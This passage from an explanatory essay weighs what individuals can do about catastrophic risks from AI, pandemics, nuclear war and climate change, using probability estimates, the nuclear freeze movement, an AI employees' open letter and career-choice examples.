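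Whether this matters for work on global risks depends on how small the chances are. The table shows the chance that one more person prevents a catastrophe, using the earlier formula and assuming that 1,100 people work on AI safety.

| Risk from AI | Doubling the effort removes 10% of the risk | Doubling the effort removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |

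All four of these probabilities are below Buffon's limit, but sensible people take many risks that small seriously. The chance of a fatal crash on a ten-mile drive in the United States is roughly 1 in 10 million, and people still wear seat belts. All four are also higher than the 1 in 100 million in Parfit's election. Even at 1 in 20 million, one more person's work would save about 400 of the people alive today in expectation, so it can be worthwhile without counting an astronomical number of future lives.

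Ignoring any chance below 1 in a million would also lead to odd advice. If each newcomer to the field had a 1 in 2 million chance of making a difference, nobody would have a reason to join. But a hundred newcomers would together have a chance of about 1 in 20,000, well above the limit, so the group should join although none of its members should.

The evidence behind these chances is a bigger worry than their size. Estimates of a voter's chance can draw on the results of many elections. The 1 in 2 million figure depends on a guess that doubling the effort would remove a tenth of the risk, which nobody has observed. For someone who gives the guess a 10% chance of being right and otherwise expects the work to achieve nothing, the figure falls to 1 in 20 million. The possibility that the work does harm lowers it further.

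## Which of these risks an individual can affect

People can make a global catastrophe less likely or improve their own chance of surviving it. The risks rank differently on these two measures, because prevention helps everyone while self-protection mostly helps one household.

By one estimate from the last section, an extra person working on AI safety has a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That lowers their own risk of death by about as much as skipping a fifty-mile drive. But it does the same for 8.3 billion other people, so it saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. Moving away from a likely nuclear target may cut a person's own risk far more, but it protects nobody else. Someone who cared only about their own survival would therefore rarely choose to work on prevention.

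### Surviving a catastrophe

Climate change gives people the most time to move out of danger. A family can leave a flooding coast years before the sea reaches its house. The World Bank has estimated that up to 216 million people may move within their own countries by 2050 because of climate change. But the people who most need to move often can't afford to, and moving doesn't protect anyone from high food prices or from a war that drought helped to start.

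A pandemic gives less warning, but cheap equipment protects well against infection. In the simple epidemic model used earlier, a person's chance of infection is 1 − e^(−exposure). With a reproduction number of 3, the typical exposure is 2.8 and the chance is 94%. A well-fitted respirator cuts the particles a person breathes in to about a tenth. Someone who wore one around other people for the whole epidemic would have an exposure of 0.28 and about a 25% chance of infection. Few people could keep that up at home and at meals, even with respirators bought in advance. A vaccine would help more, but only after some months. Both measures can also protect other people, so they contribute a little to prevention.

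In a nuclear war, distance is the main protection against the explosions. Shelter helps against fallout because the radiation fades quickly, falling after two days to about a hundredth of its level at one hour. A cellar with two weeks of food and water could save someone who lives outside the blast area. Those supplies would do little against a nuclear winter. In models of a large war, harvests are still failing three or four years later, and one adult needs more than 200 kilograms of dry grain a year. Moving to New Zealand in advance would help more, but it means leaving a job and friends because of a war that may never happen.

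Nobody knows of an effective way for one person to protect themselves from an AI takeover. A remote island offers little safety from a system that can plan a search, and if the system left people alive but powerless, no country would be outside its control. Respirators and stored water would help in a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help, or after a cyberattack on the power grid, but those are mostly cases of misuse rather than takeover. AI takeover is therefore the risk that individuals can do the least to protect themselves from, even if they consider it the top priority for prevention.

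### A Londoner's risk in 2022

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a given London resident within a month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear security researcher who had worked on the New START treaty for the US Senate, responded with his own estimates in a post listed under the Forecasting Research Institute. The last row of the table is the product of the probabilities for each step.

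| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to get out first | 25% | 70% |
| Somebody still in the city dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 24 in a million | about 355 in a million |

For a person with 50 years left to live, a 24-in-a-million risk of death shortens life by about ten hours on average. Samotsvety judged that the lost work and trouble of leaving would outweigh those ten hours, and did not recommend leaving.

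Being ready to leave provided most of the protection. On Samotsvety's figures, a London resident with no chance of escape would have faced a risk of 94 in a million. Following the news and having somewhere to go cut that to 24 in a million, so moving out at once would have removed only the remaining 24. Scoblic was much less hopeful about escape because he expected many people to try to leave London at the same time.

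He and the forecasters differed little about the chance of war. They disagreed mainly about whether leaders could stop a nuclear war from growing, which affects the second and third steps. People have argued about this since the start of the Cold War, with hardly any evidence. The estimate also depends heavily on which forecasters are counted. The figure of 24 leaves out the highest and lowest of the eight, and including them lowers it to 3.1, because one forecaster's answer was close to zero and the averaging method gives such answers great weight.

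Scoblic also objected that counting lost hours makes nuclear war sound harmless and might discourage governments from preventing it. Ten hours is a small loss for one person, but across nine million Londoners it adds up to about 10,000 years of life in one month, for London alone. Governments can therefore have good reason to put a great deal of diplomacy into reducing the risk, even when it is too small to justify one person moving house.

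In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London at about 0.02% over the next one to three months, and advised leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By the group's figures, Russia's use of such a weapon would have raised the chance to about 0.36% over the following two months. When asked directly about October alone, the same forecasters gave 0.066%, more than three times what they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to a strike. Within weeks the group added a note that the estimates seemed out of date. They were made for that crisis and don't measure London's risk today.

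### Campaigning against nuclear weapons

The nuclear freeze movement is the best-documented case of ordinary people trying to prevent a nuclear war. In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, that the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn, and that an average of 72% of Americans supported it in polls the next year.

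The campaign failed to win a freeze. The Senate rejected one, President Reagan won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated one, and the movement faded. But in April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, partly because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups into his own thinking.

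Other historians credit Reagan's personal hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, responds with memos from the Reagan White House. In one, the national security adviser called the freeze perhaps the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". In another, an aide recommended adopting the word "freeze" to "win the propaganda battle". The memos are good evidence that protest changed what officials said, but weaker evidence that it made war less likely, because the officials were trying to defeat the movement. Maar thinks they largely succeeded in 1983, when Reagan's plan for a missile shield took over the movement's momentum.

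*Efficacy of AI Activism* makes a similar distinction, giving protest 20–40% of the influence on Reagan's change of position and 5–15% of that on the treaties that followed. These are rough guesses from short case studies, but it makes sense that the figure falls as the outcome gets further from the protest. The sociologist Meyer concludes that such efforts worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while".

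The effects of narrower campaigns are easier to trace. Peace Policy, a publication of the University of Notre Dame, credits activists with helping to cut a planned force of 200 MX missiles to 50, and with persuading Congress in 1992 to stop paying for nuclear tests. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. The political scientist Heaney finds a pattern in which anti-nuclear protesters react to the Republican Party and the Democratic Party responds to the protesters. He also finds signs that protest became less effective as the debate moved from arms control to the spread of weapons to new countries.

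A senator and two peace groups had proposed a freeze before Forsberg did, and President Johnson had raised the idea in the 1960s. Her contribution was to ask for a freeze by both sides, which most Americans could accept, and to persuade rival groups to campaign for the same thing. Somebody else might have done this later, but few people have a better claim to have started a mass movement.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021, has achieved much less so far. By its first review conference, in late 2026, 75 countries had ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). The president of the campaign behind the treaty nevertheless said the conference had influenced them. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans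 and a broader French compensation law. Both may help people harmed by past tests, but neither changes the chance of a war.

Supporters also say in *Five ways the ban has impact* that the treaty has led financial institutions to keep $4.7 trillion out of companies that make nuclear weapons. Other investors can buy the same shares, so this doesn't show that anyone built fewer weapons. The Toda Peace Institute's *After five years, what impact has the nuclear ban treaty had* links the treaty to a 2022 statement in which the G20 countries, including several with nuclear weapons, condemned nuclear threats. Russia's threats over Ukraine had given them an obvious reason to do so even without the treaty.

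Some trends have gone the other way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that public opinion in countries under American nuclear protection has moved in favour of the weapons. Four NATO members observed the treaty's first meeting in 2022, and none attended in March 2025. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745.

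Officials can work on more specific measures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Participants considered a shared crisis communication system the most promising policy, ahead of the far more widely discussed ideas of promising never to use nuclear weapons first and ending the US president's sole power to launch them.

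The experts also estimated that reviews to find and fix the causes of accidental launches would cut the risk by 20%, according to a summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. If an official had a 1% chance of getting the nuclear-armed states to carry out such reviews, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 5% × 20% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. With at least ten million lives at stake, that would save an expected 1,000 lives or more, or at least 200 using the superforecasters' 1% risk. Hardly any protester could expect to save that many, but very few people hold such a job.

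### Pandemics and climate change

Research has a better record against disease than campaigning has against nuclear weapons. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to mRNA stopped it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Fifteen years later, two of the main Covid-19 vaccines used that change. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines of all kinds saved between 14 and 20 million lives in their first year. Thousands of people developed, tested and delivered those vaccines, so Karikó and Weissman's share is impossible to measure, but it is unusually clear how their work helped save lives.

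Scientists can also lower the risk by stopping dangerous research. The biologist Kate Adamala had been trying to build a mirror cell before she joined the 2024 warning against mirror bacteria and gave the project up. Few such projects existed, so her decision removed a noticeable part of the worldwide effort.

An insider can reveal a danger that outsiders don't know exists. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret weapons programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow about it, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Disclosure doesn't always end a weapons programme. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison, and Israel kept the weapons. Pasechnik's disclosure may have worked better because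 the Soviet programme broke a treaty, which gave other governments grounds to demand its end.

Of these risks, climate change is the one nearly everyone contributes to directly. On the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so a person who emits ten tonnes a year for 50 years adds roughly two ten-billionths of a degree. That contribution doesn't depend on reaching a threshold, but a person can easily achieve more by playing a small part in changing a law. A few members of parliament drafted Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, which guaranteed a price for solar power. The demand it created helped make solar panels cheap around the world.

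Protest may have had more effect on climate policy than on nuclear weapons. *Efficacy of AI Activism* attributes 40–70% of the influence on specific British emissions cuts in 2019 to protest. The upper end looks too high, at least for the net-zero target, because the government had asked its advisers about one in October 2018, six months before the largest protests.

Voting affects all these risks, since the same government sets policy on nuclear weapons, vaccines, emissions and AI. Voting is a good use of an hour, even for someone whose career can affect only one of these risks.

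### Who can influence AI

Some people think outsiders can do almost nothing about AI, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and only a few governments could stop them. The companies also face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains an advantage by continuing to race, whatever the others do. Persuading one company to slow down could achieve little, because its rivals would carry on.

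Others argue that the same concentration of power gives unusual influence to people who work with the few decision-makers, particularly while the field is young and governments are still writing the rules. A safety researcher at a large AI company may be able to talk to its chief scientist, while few people who worry about nuclear war can talk to a president.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, is a good test of both opinions. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 a few days later, by Willison's (2026) count. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers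 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which he calls the most important open letter in years. He credits its careful wording. The letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now, so people could sign it without agreeing about how large the danger is. One signature among 1,200 hardly mattered. The people who chose the words probably had far more influence, much as Forsberg did when she asked for a freeze by both sides.

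It is harder to show that the letter changed anything else. Sam Altman said that summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios connects his change of tone to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter appeared. In *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, Engadget doubted that the government would act and thought the best time to intervene had been before companies invested billions.

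The endorsements also required little of the companies, because the letter asked the government to do the work. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked more of their employers in another letter, which urged them to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Employees seem to have more influence when their request requires little of their employers.

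Resignations have had a similar effect. Coxon's departure from Anthropic put the danger on front pages and led other researchers to state their own fears. Soon afterwards, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked its speaker to cancel a planned recess until Congress had passed bipartisan AI measures, as TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* reports. A bipartisan group also asked House leaders for new rules, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The group wrote of "warning shots", which seems to refer more to the agent break-ins than to a resignation. A person can also resign only once, and loses access to decision-makers by leaving.

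These were requests, and seven weeks after the employees' letter, members of Congress were still asking for a law. California already had one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The governor signed it ten months before "Pacing the Frontier", so the letter can't have caused it, but the law does make it less risky for the next insider to speak out.

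People outside AI companies have some influence, because the companies need land, electricity and permits for their data centres. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that a moratorium on new data centres was becoming a mainstream demand among House Democrats in July. A moratorium might just move construction to another state or country, but voters can demand one without understanding how the models work.

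Insiders have clearly changed what companies and politicians discuss, but nobody has yet shown that they made an AI catastrophe less likely. The nuclear freeze campaign was at about the same stage in 1982.

### Four people and one estimate

What a person can do about a risk depends on their skills as well as on the risk. A rough way to combine these is

risk size × share of the risk that an average newcomer removes × personal advantage

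Personal advantage is how much more or less a person achieves than an average newcomer would, after allowing for the work others would have done anyway. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows the chance that an average newcomer prevents an existential catastrophe.

| Risk | Size | Share removed | Chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in a million |
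| Engineered pandemics | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 in a million |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in a million |

The next table shows these chances multiplied by each person's advantage, which is in brackets. The results are again chances in a million. The donor gives enough to pay for one average newcomer in any field, so their advantage is always 1.

| Person | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | When to switch |
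|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | **25** (×5) | 1 (×0.5) | 0.2 (×0.2) | if AI risk is over 25 times smaller |
| Arms-control official | 5 (×1) | 1 (×0.5) | **10** (×10) | if AI risk is over 2 times larger |
| Microbiologist | 2.5 (×0.5) | **10** (×5) | 0.1 (×0.1) | if AI risk is over 4 times larger |
| Donor | **5** (×1) | 2 (×1) | 1 (×1) | if AI risk is over 2.5 times smaller |

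Suppose new evidence cuts the estimate for AI from 5% to 0.5%. Only the donor should change direction, because the donor's result for AI falls to 0.5 and the money should now go to pandemic defence. The engineer's result for AI falls to 2.5, which is still better than the engineer's other options. The official and the microbiologist were already working on other risks.

An accurate estimate of AI risk therefore matters most to people who could do many things roughly equally well, such as donors and students who haven't specialised. An experienced microbiologist can ignore most of the argument about whether p(doom) is 1% or 10%.

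The engineer's choice depends on having no good alternative. An engineer who could build software for detecting outbreaks might have an advantage of 2 in pandemics, which gives a result of 4 and makes it right to switch after the tenfold fall. The official's choice could also change under different estimates. Ord's 10% for AI would make the two fields equal. The tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asks for would probably include ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement, which arms-control officials already know about. If that raised the official's advantage in AI from 1 to 3, AI would be the better choice even at 5%.

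Other people would react to the new estimate too. If so many left AI safety that the field shrank to a quarter of its size, each remaining dollar would do about four times as much, and the donor would have no reason to leave. The field may be growing instead. Guggenheim reports that newly rich employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for causes to support. If much of their money goes to AI safety, an ordinary donor will achieve less there.

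### Worry and the feeling of control

How much control people feel they have over a risk affects how dangerous it seems. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, discussed this with Broad and Metz in September 2026 for *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*. He said people accept the dangers they are used to and fear new ones, so they think flying is more dangerous than driving when it isn't. He thinks public concern about AI is strong because AI "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control".

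Mistaking a feeling of control for actual control can kill people. Drivers feel in control because they hold the wheel, though they can't control the other cars. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

Hammitt's explanation doesn't show that people are too afraid of AI, because a new and poorly understood risk can also be large. People can check their fear of flying against deaths per mile, but no such record exists for AI takeover, so nobody can tell how well their fear of it matches the risk.

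Having some control can also distort judgement. A person with a well-stocked cellar may feel safer from nuclear war than they are. An engineer who builds AI may trust a system because they know how to switch it off today. Safety researchers have a reason to overestimate the risk, since a high risk makes their work more important. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many people in the field fit every event into a story they have been telling for more than a decade.

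The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to concern themselves only with what is in their power. This advice is more useful for deciding how to spend time, which should depend on how much difference a person can make. It is poor advice for estimating a risk, because an asteroid is no less likely to hit the earth when nobody can deflect it. Most people can't protect themselves from an AI takeover and can do only a little to help prevent one, and worrying doesn't help them do either.

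But how much control people have depends partly on how many of them worry. No American in 1980 could do much alone about the arms race, but if all of them had stopped worrying for that reason, Reagan's staff would have had no public concern to discuss in their memos. Worry is useful when it leads someone to vote, give money, change jobs or make a plan, and mostly a burden after that. For example, a Londoner in October 2022 could decide to leave if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, arrange somewhere to stay, and then stop checking the news every hour.
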